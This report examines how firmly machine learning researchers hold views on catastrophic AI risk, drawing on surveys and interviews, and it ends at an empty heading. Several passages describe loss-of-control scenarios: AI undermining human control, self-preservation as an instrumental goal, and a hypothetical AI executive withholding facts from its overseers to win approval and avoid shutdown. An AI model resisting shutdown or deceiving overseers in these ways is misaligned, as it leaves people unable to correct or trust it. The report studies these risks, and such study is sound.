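# Why most machine learning researchers hold no firm view on catastrophic AI risk

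## What does it mean to hold no firm view on catastrophic AI risk?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers built the systems behind today's chatbots, image generators and software agents. Some of them think that later systems of this kind could cause a catastrophe for civilisation, others think the idea is fantasy, and the public argument is mostly between these two camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, puts it at effectively zero. Surveys and interviews suggest that many researchers belong to neither camp and have never settled what they think,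 though how many depends a good deal on what counts as a settled view.

### The people and the risk

A machine learning researcher is someone who publishes on learning systems or develops them, in a university or a company. Surveys usually sample authors because they are easier to count. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, drew authors from the AI categories of arXiv, a public server for papers. Their sample also included scientists from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. Field accepted people with graduate coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience, and deliberately included AI safety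 researchers, who work on the technology's dangers. Both of the larger surveys can miss an engineer who trains large models at a company and publishes nothing.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation. Such harm could come about in two main ways. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and AI helps, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon. In loss of control, harm can occur without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three conditions: the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Existential risk is the part of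 catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of control over the future.

A researcher can have a firm view about one route to catastrophe and none about the other. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues was not worried about a "gone-rogue AI itself" but worried a good deal about what people do with far more "stupid" systems. If a survey asked this person for a single probability of catastrophe, the answer would leave out most of that.

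Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. It can fail because developers gave the system only a stand-in for the goal they wanted, or because the system learned the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

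Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but there is no agreed threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Field's survey set it at doing scientific research better than the best human scientists, and O'Donovan and colleagues left the term undefined. Someone who expects AI to match a well-educated adult soon, but to surpass the best scientists much later, could give quite different answers to these surveys without having changed their mind.

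### Four signs of a firm view

A firm view is an opinion that its holder has thought about. The signs of one are that the person has encountered the question before, can give reasons, gives the same answer when the question is reworded, and acts consistently with that answer. At the other extreme is the non-attitude, an answer that a survey respondent with no opinion makes up on the spot. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that many voters had no real opinions even on the major issues of the day.

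It is hard to establish whether a person has encountered the question of catastrophic AI risk. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, used a five-point scale of familiarity with AI safety that ran from "first time hearing of the concept" to having worked on it. Because people rate themselves on this scale, they may overstate their familiarity. Field asked instead about particular ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Familiarity with specific ideas is harder to fake, but this method can miss researchers who have thought for years about systems that resist shutdown without ever learning the term used in the safety literature.

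Having reasons is a stricter test of whether someone holds a firm view. The reasons need not be good, but they must be definite enough for a colleague to dispute, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Field asked respondents whether they agreed with that sentence and eight others, all drawn from objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews. But someone who had never thought about shutdown could still tick "agree". The evidence of a firm view is stronger if the person offers the reason unprompted and has some reply when a colleague asks what happens if the system has copied itself elsewhere.

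One sign of a firm view is that a person gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Checking for this guards against framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by a question's phrasing rather than its content. If the content changes, a firm view should produce a different answer, so the check has to distinguish changes in wording from changes in content. It also requires asking the same person more than once. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of their question about human extinction but showed each respondent only one. That is a sensible way to test whether the group's answers hold steady, but it doesn't show whether any particular researcher's would.

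One changed answer is weak evidence that a person has no firm view. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same either-or questions, mostly about policies or candidates, twice in one sitting, with a few other questions in between. On average, 23% switched answers. Jenke and King argue that most of this switching comes from a randomness in human choice that persists even when people have real preferences. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would switch half the time, so a single switch is only about twice as likely from a coin-tosser as from an average respondent. Switching on three different questions would be stronger evidence, since it is about ten times as likely from the coin-tosser (0.5³ against 0.23³), provided that one switch does not make another more likely. Jenke and King did not study AI researchers, whose rate of switching may differ.

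Conduct is the hardest sign to interpret. A view about risk might affect which projects a researcher chooses, what they teach, what work they refuse and which public statements they sign. But many researchers have little freedom to act on their views, and someone who thinks the danger is real may reasonably leave it to colleagues with more suitable skills. Inaction is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has no firm view. Stronger evidence is conduct that contradicts a stated view, as when someone writes "20%" for the chance of human extinction but has never spent an hour reading about it.

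A view can be firm without being correct, extreme or precise. A researcher who puts the risk somewhere between 1% and 30%, and can explain why they can't narrow the range, may show all four signs.

### Six states that are easy to confuse

People who say "I don't really have a view" can mean several things, and so can people who appear to have one.

| State | What the person might say | Is there a firm view? |
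|---|---|---|
| Never having considered the question | "Nobody has asked me that before." | No |
| Having heard of it without thinking it through | "It comes up at lunch. I suppose it could happen." | No |
| Uncertainty after thought | "I've read both sides and the evidence doesn't settle it." | Yes, about the evidence, though without a single estimate |
| Ambivalence | "It could cure cancer and it could kill us." | Often, if the person has weighed the two |
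| Indifference | "Maybe so. It's not my problem." | Usually not |
| Confident denial | "It won't happen." | Yes, if there are reasons behind it |

Surveys can identify the top two rows fairly directly. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey that Grace and colleagues reported, describes in its *FAQ* a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest of the five answers is "I can't remember thinking about this", the second is that it has come up in conversation a few times, and the fourth is the first to describe having thought enough to have one's own views.

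Ambivalence means seeing both high risks and high benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues take that definition from a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who counted ambivalent AI scientists separately from indifferent ones and found that the ambivalent were the largest group. An ambivalent researcher has conflicting opinions, and their answer may depend on which comes to mind. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people are conflicted on most political issues and answer surveys from whatever is at the top of their heads. On that account, a researcher could sincerely put the risk of catastrophe at 2% after reading about a new cancer drug and at 10% after reading about a cyberattack. They would have reasons for both answers, but no firm view until they had weighed one side against the other.

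Indifference concerns how much the question matters to someone, which is separate from how likely they think the catastrophe is. A researcher can become indifferent by thinking the question through. One of Field's nine statements was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and a researcher could reach that view through a respectable argument about the limits of current methods. To a colleague, that researcher would look the same as one who simply doesn't care.

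People can also deny the risk without holding a firm view. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing most worried them about AI, one wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." That answer might summarize a considered argument that programs have no goals of their own, or it might equally reflect little thought about the question.

Survey non-respondents also include people who had a reason for refusing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions AI Impacts had sent and declined to answer them, arguing that their framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. In the data, he is indistinguishable from someone who deleted the email unread.

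### Three researchers who write "5%"

Suppose three researchers answer the same survey question about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and all three write 5%.

Three researchers could each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% for different reasons. The first is a specialist who has studied the question for years. She puts a 50% chance on AI systems becoming able to undermine human control, a 20% chance on such systems tending to do it, and a 40% chance on people deploying them where they would succeed. These multiply to 4%, and she adds one point for misuse. The second is a doctoral student in computer vision who has heard the subject mentioned and is guessing. He thinks zero would look arrogant and 50% would look mad, so he writes 5% to mean "small". The third is an engineer who privately thinks the idea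 is nonsense but answers 5% to avoid seeming dismissive of colleagues who worry about it.

Survey methodologists are familiar with what the student and the engineer are doing. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys in AI research, lists satisficing (giving an adequate answer instead of looking for the most accurate one) and acquiescence bias (tending to agree with a question whatever one's real attitude).

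The specialist, the engineer and the student have all at least heard of the question, so familiarity with it does little to distinguish them. Asking for their reasons does distinguish them, because the specialist's reasons lead to 5%, the engineer's lead to zero, and the student has none. So the engineer holds a firm view, confidently denying the risk, but the survey has recorded a different view.

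Rewording the question would reveal the same differences more slowly. If the survey asked only about humans losing control of AI systems, the specialist would subtract the one percentage point for misuse and write 4%, because the content had changed. If it asked for "one chance in how many?", the specialist would write one in 20, while the student might write one in 10,000, which is 500 times smaller than 5%. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The engineer would agree with whatever each question suggested, saying on one page that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and on the next that such risks are overstated. The three people's conduct would reveal the least, since it is quite possible that none of them has ever worked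 on safety.

According to AI Impacts, respondents to the 2023 survey who had thought little or very little about the matter gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as respondents overall. AI Impacts cites this to show that people with a special interest in AI risk did not drive the headline result, and it is good evidence for that. But it also means that a reader can infer very little from an answer of 5% about how much thought went into it.

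### Failure or restraint?

Some people see having no view as a failure of responsibility. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed that those who create AI systems should answer for their real-world effects, and it is hard to answer for effects one has never considered. AI Impacts argues that governments will make bets about the future of AI anyway, and that the guesses of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding.

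Others see the lack of a firm view as scientific restraint. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says the evidence on catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from capability evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, and from expert assessments. A researcher who declines to give a probability may fairly point out that their estimate would become part of that evidence. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the demand for probabilities itself because it masks the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science.

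The two sides are often describing different people. "Restraint" describes Dietterich, or anyone else who has considered the question and will not put a figure on it. It is a much weaker defence of someone who has never considered the question, because people can't withhold judgement on an argument they don't know.

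## What do surveys show, and how firm are the answers?

The most quoted figure on AI researchers and catastrophe is 5%, the median probability that respondents to surveys by AI Impacts gave to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be right, because researchers can take the danger seriously and still worry more about something else. Neither group set out to count the researchers who hold a firm view, so readers have to infer that number from who answered, what they read and how the answers changed with the wording.

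### Three rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. In the central question, respondents assume that the world will eventually have "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (for example, fast-growing human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

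*AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports 355 answers to this question in the 2016 survey, in which about one in five of the researchers contacted took part. The median probability they gave to the extremely bad outcome was 5%. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. The median was again 5%, but *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that the share who gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9%.

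The 2023 round was much larger. AI Impacts contacted authors from six conferences and journals at 18,459 working email addresses and offered them $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The median answer was 5% for the third time, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the earlier venues and the newly added ones, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain these declines.

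Few respondents were certain that AI would lead to catastrophe or that it would not. In 2023, 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Even among those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Because "extremely bad" is vague, AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues and from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

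| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
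| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A 5% median means that half of respondents gave 5% or more. AI Impacts has warned against the common misreading that 5% of researchers expect extinction.

### What most worries researchers?

O'Donovan and colleagues distrusted forecasts and asked mostly about attitudes. They started with 165,226 authors of AI papers posted to arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and participants were not paid. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About three-quarters of these people worked in universities or research organisations.

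Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried sorting the answers with software, then gave up and read them all. Karanam describes doing most of this work over a summer in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. There were 51 categories, and an answer could go into up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, or about 126 people.

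That count excludes four related categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), and human disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk included, the combined share is between 4.0%, if the five categories overlapped as much as possible, and 12.0%, if no answer fell into more than one.

Even 12.0% may understate worry about catastrophe. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen would probably have been counted under malicious use, along with people thinking of fraud or spam. Karanam notes that few of those who wrote about misuse gave specific cases, so they can't be separated now. The figure could also be too high, since the example given for "advanced AI" is a respondent who called AGI the most interesting worry, which isn't a prediction of disaster.

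The larger difficulty is that asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show how seriously they take their other worries. Most homeowners, asked what worried them most about their house, might mention the roof or the heating bill. Very few would say fire, though nearly all of them insure against it. Similarly, a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still write "misinformation" because it is already happening.

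Grace and colleagues got quite different results by letting respondents rate each worry separately. They asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Some 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Each scenario drew one of those answers from more than 30% of respondents, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. The share of researchers worried about an AI catastrophe is therefore about one in thirty when it has to be their greatest worry, and more than three in ten when they rate it separately.

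Asking people to name their greatest worry is even less useful for identifying those with no view. Someone who wrote "jobs" may have decided that extinction is impossible, may think it quite likely, or may never have considered it.

### Other surveys, and their age

Bao, Calice and Brossard come closer to measuring indecision. They asked 2,352 AI scientists about AI's risks and benefits and used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues, describing the results in 2025, reported that 40.9% of the scientists were ambivalent, 28.8% "ambiguous", 20.6% positive, 9.5% sceptical and 0.2%, about five people, indifferent. Larger shares of the public were ambiguous (45.9%) and indifferent (3.1%).

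These profiles concern AI's effects on society in general, and a scientist could have clear opinions about jobs and privacy but none about extinction. "Ambiguous" sounds like the closest label to "no firm view", and if it is read that way, well under half of AI scientists lack a firm view on AI's general effects. The ambivalent group is hard to classify because it could include people who have weighed the two sides as well as people who simply agree with both.

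The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in 2024 about AI's effects on different parts of society. The experts were more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. These results measure optimism and research priorities, but are little help in judging how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

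Several older surveys asked about catastrophic outcomes, and Grace and colleagues summarize them. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the same range of outcomes as AI Impacts, from extremely good to extremely bad, and 524 of 2,652 took part. The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than AI Impacts found before or after. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed authors from computational linguistics conferences and got 327 responses from a target population of 6,323. Of these, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a forecasting study the same year, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The expert sample was small, and the margin of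 error ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

All these results date from around 2024 or earlier. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by late 2025. Field warns that findings only a few years old may no longer hold, because AI has progressed so fast. The large surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, and some researchers who had no view then may have one now.

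### Is 5% an artefact of who answered, or of what they read?

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them. He objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He told Scientific American that almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and pointed out that they weren't asked to back up their predictions.

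Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey but later regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that those who replied would be more junior, and noted that AI Impacts had left out two conferences devoted to AI and ethics.

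AI Impacts has addressed the worry about non-response. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would mention extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts also calculated that the medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned.

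On Mitchell's point, Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to take part, at 69% of the base rate. But their answers were much like everyone else's, with 59.0% giving the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. People working in industry were also under-represented, but the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia.

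This is a convincing reply for 2023 to the charge that frightened people dominated the sample. It is less convincing for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. It doesn't answer Dietterich's main objection, which was about how the questions affect anyone who answers them. Grace responded that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

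Respondents almost never left a question blank, which makes non-attitudes hard to detect, because people with no opinion should sometimes skip some. They could skip every question except the one about five outcomes, which produced the famous 5% and 38% figures. A researcher who had never thought about that question had to enter numbers adding up to 100 or quit the survey.

### What happens when the wording changes?

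In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer was a 10% chance of extinction from losing control of AI, but a 5% chance of extinction from AI by any route. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is one of the routes. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs.

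The doubling of the median makes the difference between the two groups look larger than it is. In 2023, 51% of respondents to the control question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of respondents to the broader one. Because those shares fall on either side of 50%, a difference of four percentage points was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%. The mean was also higher for the control question, but by a smaller proportion, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%.

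A second comparison is more revealing because it involves the same people. Within about a quarter of an hour, every respondent answered the question about five outcomes and one of the three extinction questions. Extinction ought to count as an extremely bad outcome, so its probability should be no higher. But the mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and between 14.4% and 19.4% for extinction or disempowerment.

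Some of this discrepancy has innocent explanations. A respondent might expect humanity to lose power to machines but still live quite well, and so not rate disempowerment as "extremely bad". Respondents also had to divide 100% among the five outcomes, which holds each number down, while they answered extinction questions separately. The medians mostly agree, so the discrepancy may come from a minority who gave very high numbers when asked about extinction on its own. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online, so someone could count how many individuals were inconsistent without a new survey.

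Asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no may also change the answer. In 2022, 64% of the computational linguists rejected the idea that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century. In the same year, a majority of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5% chance to something like human extinction. These were different people, the linguists' question was limited to this century, and some might call a 5% chance implausible. Still, asking for a percentage suggests that there is one to give, and a person who would say "no" to a colleague may enter 5% on a survey.

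The largest framing effects concern dates. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. A further group predicted when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and gave a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. Grace and colleagues find this surprising, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. About 200 respondents gave a lower probability for a later year than for an earlier one, which is impossible because a machine built by 2033 has also been built by 2043. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers.

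Researchers whose expected date for AI's arrival moves by 17 years with the form of the question probably don't have a worked-out picture of the future on which to base a risk estimate. Someone can still be vague about when AI will arrive but clear about what it would do.

Many researchers also readily agree with the case for concern. AI Impacts showed respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. 54% then called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. On other questions, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

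Someone with a fairly sophisticated view could consistently believe that the problem is real, that it can wait, that it deserves more money and that the public worries about the wrong version of it. But someone could also give the same four answers by agreeing with whatever each question suggested.

### What do 5% and 50% mean?

The worst-case calculation by AI Impacts shows how the answers bunch together. On the extinction questions in 2023, the 45th percentile and the median were both 5%, so at least one respondent in twenty wrote exactly 5%. Because respondents round their answers, small differences between medians carry little information. Rounding alone doesn't show that they were guessing, since a specialist whose estimate came to 4.3% would probably write 5% too.

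Some critics suspect that people who write 5% really mean something far smaller. The evidence is the study mentioned earlier, in which college graduates' estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when researchers showed them the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5. It grants that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better as tiny fractions. The reply is fair for people who have a tiny number in mind, but it doesn't cover those who have no number in mind and pick 5 because it sounds modest.

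An answer of 50% is ambiguous. In work published around 2000, Baruch Fischhoff, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people give 50% far more often than their beliefs could justify. Many seem to use "fifty-fifty" to mean "I have no idea". The excess shrank when people marked a printed scale instead of supplying their own number. Researchers on the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, later added a follow-up question for people who had answered 50% to certain questions, asking whether they thought the two outcomes equally likely or were just unsure. Many chose "unsure".

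Surveys of AI researchers could easily adopt that follow-up. It would matter most for the extinction questions, where respondents type a single percentage. On the question about five outcomes, a person with no idea can instead put 20% in every box. AI Impacts would then count that person among those who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 9% of respondents put at least half of their points on the worst outcome. They are more likely to have meant it, because they had to take those points from the other four outcomes.

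Guesses can change a survey's summary figures. Suppose, for example, that nine researchers have thought about the risk and six have not. Of the six, three write 0% because extinction sounds absurd, one writes 5% to mean "small", and two write 50% to mean "don't know".

| Invented group | Answers (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine researchers with considered views | 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 7, 10, 10 | 5% | 5% |
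| Six guessers | 0, 0, 0, 5, 50, 50 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| All fifteen | All of the above | 5% | 10% |

Adding the guessers doubles the mean but doesn't change the median. In the real results, the mean is also well above the median, at 16.2% compared with 5% on the general extinction question. This doesn't show that guessers caused the gap, because every figure in the bottom row would be the same if the two people who wrote 50% were convinced pessimists who had studied the question for years.

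### Would the same person give the same answer again?

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose the middle option, "neither". That 25% could include people who had never thought about the question, people who found the arguments evenly balanced, and people who objected to the word "inevitable" or to "AGI", which the survey left undefined. So at most a quarter of respondents used the middle option to say that they had no opinion.

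Researchers may also be reluctant to admit that they have no view. When asked which texts and images AI companies may use for training, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in a separate poll. The researchers probably did know more about that subject, which is close to their work. But the habit of having an answer could easily carry over to questions where they have no special knowledge.

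Philip Converse's 1964 evidence for non-attitudes came from a University of Michigan survey that interviewed the same sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have matched their 1960 answers less closely than their 1958 answers. Instead, the match was about equally weak over two years and over four. Converse proposed that one group held steady opinions, while the rest answered more or less at random each time.

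Later researchers disputed how many people belonged in the random group. In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen blamed most of the instability on vague questions. Jenke and King found that people with real preferences also switch answers, which suggests caution in treating a switch as a sign of random answering. But both sides drew their conclusions from people who had answered the same questions more than once.

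No large survey of AI researchers has tracked the same people from year to year. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and reasonably cites this as evidence that the result is robust. It is robust for the group, but individual researchers could still be changing their answers. In the invented dataset, the six guessers could swap answers every year without changing the median or mean.

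### How much of the claim is measured?

The closest thing to a direct measurement is the AI Impacts question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Grace and colleagues count 1,113 people who chose either that or the next answer down, "a lot", which is the lowest answer that mentions having views of one's own. That is 40% of all respondents, which would mean that most did not claim to have thought enough to form a view.

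The count of 1,113 people who had thought a lot or more may be wrong. In the same table, 71% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%, but the median in another table for people who had thought more is 5%. These figures can't both be right. If the first table's columns are swapped, the count drops to 621, or 22%, but it is a minority either way.

The true share with a firm view may be higher or lower than the survey figure. It may be higher because some of the people who chose the middle answer, "a moderate amount", surely have opinions they could defend, even though the example given for that answer was reading something now and again. It may be lower because respondents were describing themselves, and "social impacts" covers far more than catastrophe. A researcher who has thought hard about unemployment but barely considered extinction could truthfully choose "a lot".

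People who have thought more about the subject seem to answer differently. On the extinction questions, those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues caution that thinking about the subject may make people worry, but worry may also lead people to think about it.

Rough survey measurements from 2023 show that most researchers who responded did not claim to have thought enough about a broader subject to have their own views on it. Surveys also show that answers about risk differ between groups given different wordings, and that average answers from the same people don't fit together well. It is plausible to infer from these findings that most machine learning researchers hold no firm view on catastrophic risk, but no large survey has tested this by asking the same researchers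 twice, in different words, and having them explain their answers.

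## Do researchers know the arguments, and how do they answer them?

Interviews can test whether a researcher who gives an answer also has reasons for it, which surveys mostly miss. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, presented the case for worrying about advanced AI to 97 researchers individually and asked what they thought of it. Most had heard of AI safety, but fewer than half had heard of alignment. Nearly all had a reply, though a fair number both accepted and rejected the same argument within the hour.

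### Ninety-seven conversations

According to *Interviews*, Gates's online archive of the project, 92 of the researchers were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Most people ignored the email (Gates recalled a response rate usually below 5%), so the final sample wasn't random and favoured sociable people with time to spare. But the invitation asked about AI's benefits and risks without mentioning AI safety, so supporters of safety research had no special reason to accept. About two-thirds of the interviewees worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

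In the interviews Gates describes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), 76% of interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates remarked that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the world fifty or more years ahead. The interviews were paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes, held months before ChatGPT's release, and Gates used its predecessor GPT-3 as the example of recent progress.

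Gates asked researchers whether AI would ever have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives, and if so when. At some point in the conversation, 75% said it would. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% after more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. Another 22% said it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current methods leading there.

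Nine people said that such AI would never arrive, but also gave a rough date for it. Gates's team checked four of these transcripts and found that the dates came later in the conversation, so these people had probably changed their minds as they talked. Someone who moves from "never" to a date in under an hour had probably not thought much about the question beforehand, even if they reasoned carefully at the time.

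### Two arguments and the usual replies

The first argument was about alignment. Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner wants it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into a mathematical target that a system can optimise. If this stays hard, highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous.

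In the second argument, about shutdown, the same AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people switch it off. It also needs their approval, which they give after reading a one-page memo, so it leaves out facts that might make them refuse. Staying switched on and getting approval help it do whatever else it is trying to do, even though nobody has programmed it to want to survive. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence.

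Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18, nearly a fifth, did both. For the shutdown argument the figures were 55 and 51 out of 91, so at least 15 did both. Some of these people presumably changed their minds. Others may have accepted that systems will fall short of what designers intend, but denied that this is dangerous. The counts are also rough, since one person sorted most of the answers and nobody checked them all. Still, the overlap on the alignment argument is what one would expect if many researchers were working out their opinion on the spot.

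One common reply was that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of building AI, though answers in this category varied considerably. Other researchers said that humans have alignment problems too, that engineers would test a system before releasing it, or that alignment needn't be perfect. On shutdown, researchers usually replied that nobody would design a training objective that gave an AI an incentive to avoid it, and that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen interviewees volunteered that misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 that other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

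Some of these replies require more thought than others. "Engineers will test it" is specific enough that a colleague could ask how a test would catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching. "Somebody will fix it" gives a colleague much less to dispute. Many interviewees also assumed that society, governments or the leading AI companies had the risk under control, or would by the time it became urgent. A researcher who believes this has a reason not to form a view on the arguments.

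Gates also asked people, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment themselves. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. People who weren't interested tended to say that it wasn't their problem because they had other priorities and skills. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first. To avoid annoying people who had rejected the arguments, Gates asked them this question less often, so the true share of interested people was probably lower than 13 in 55.

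### Did the conversations change anything?

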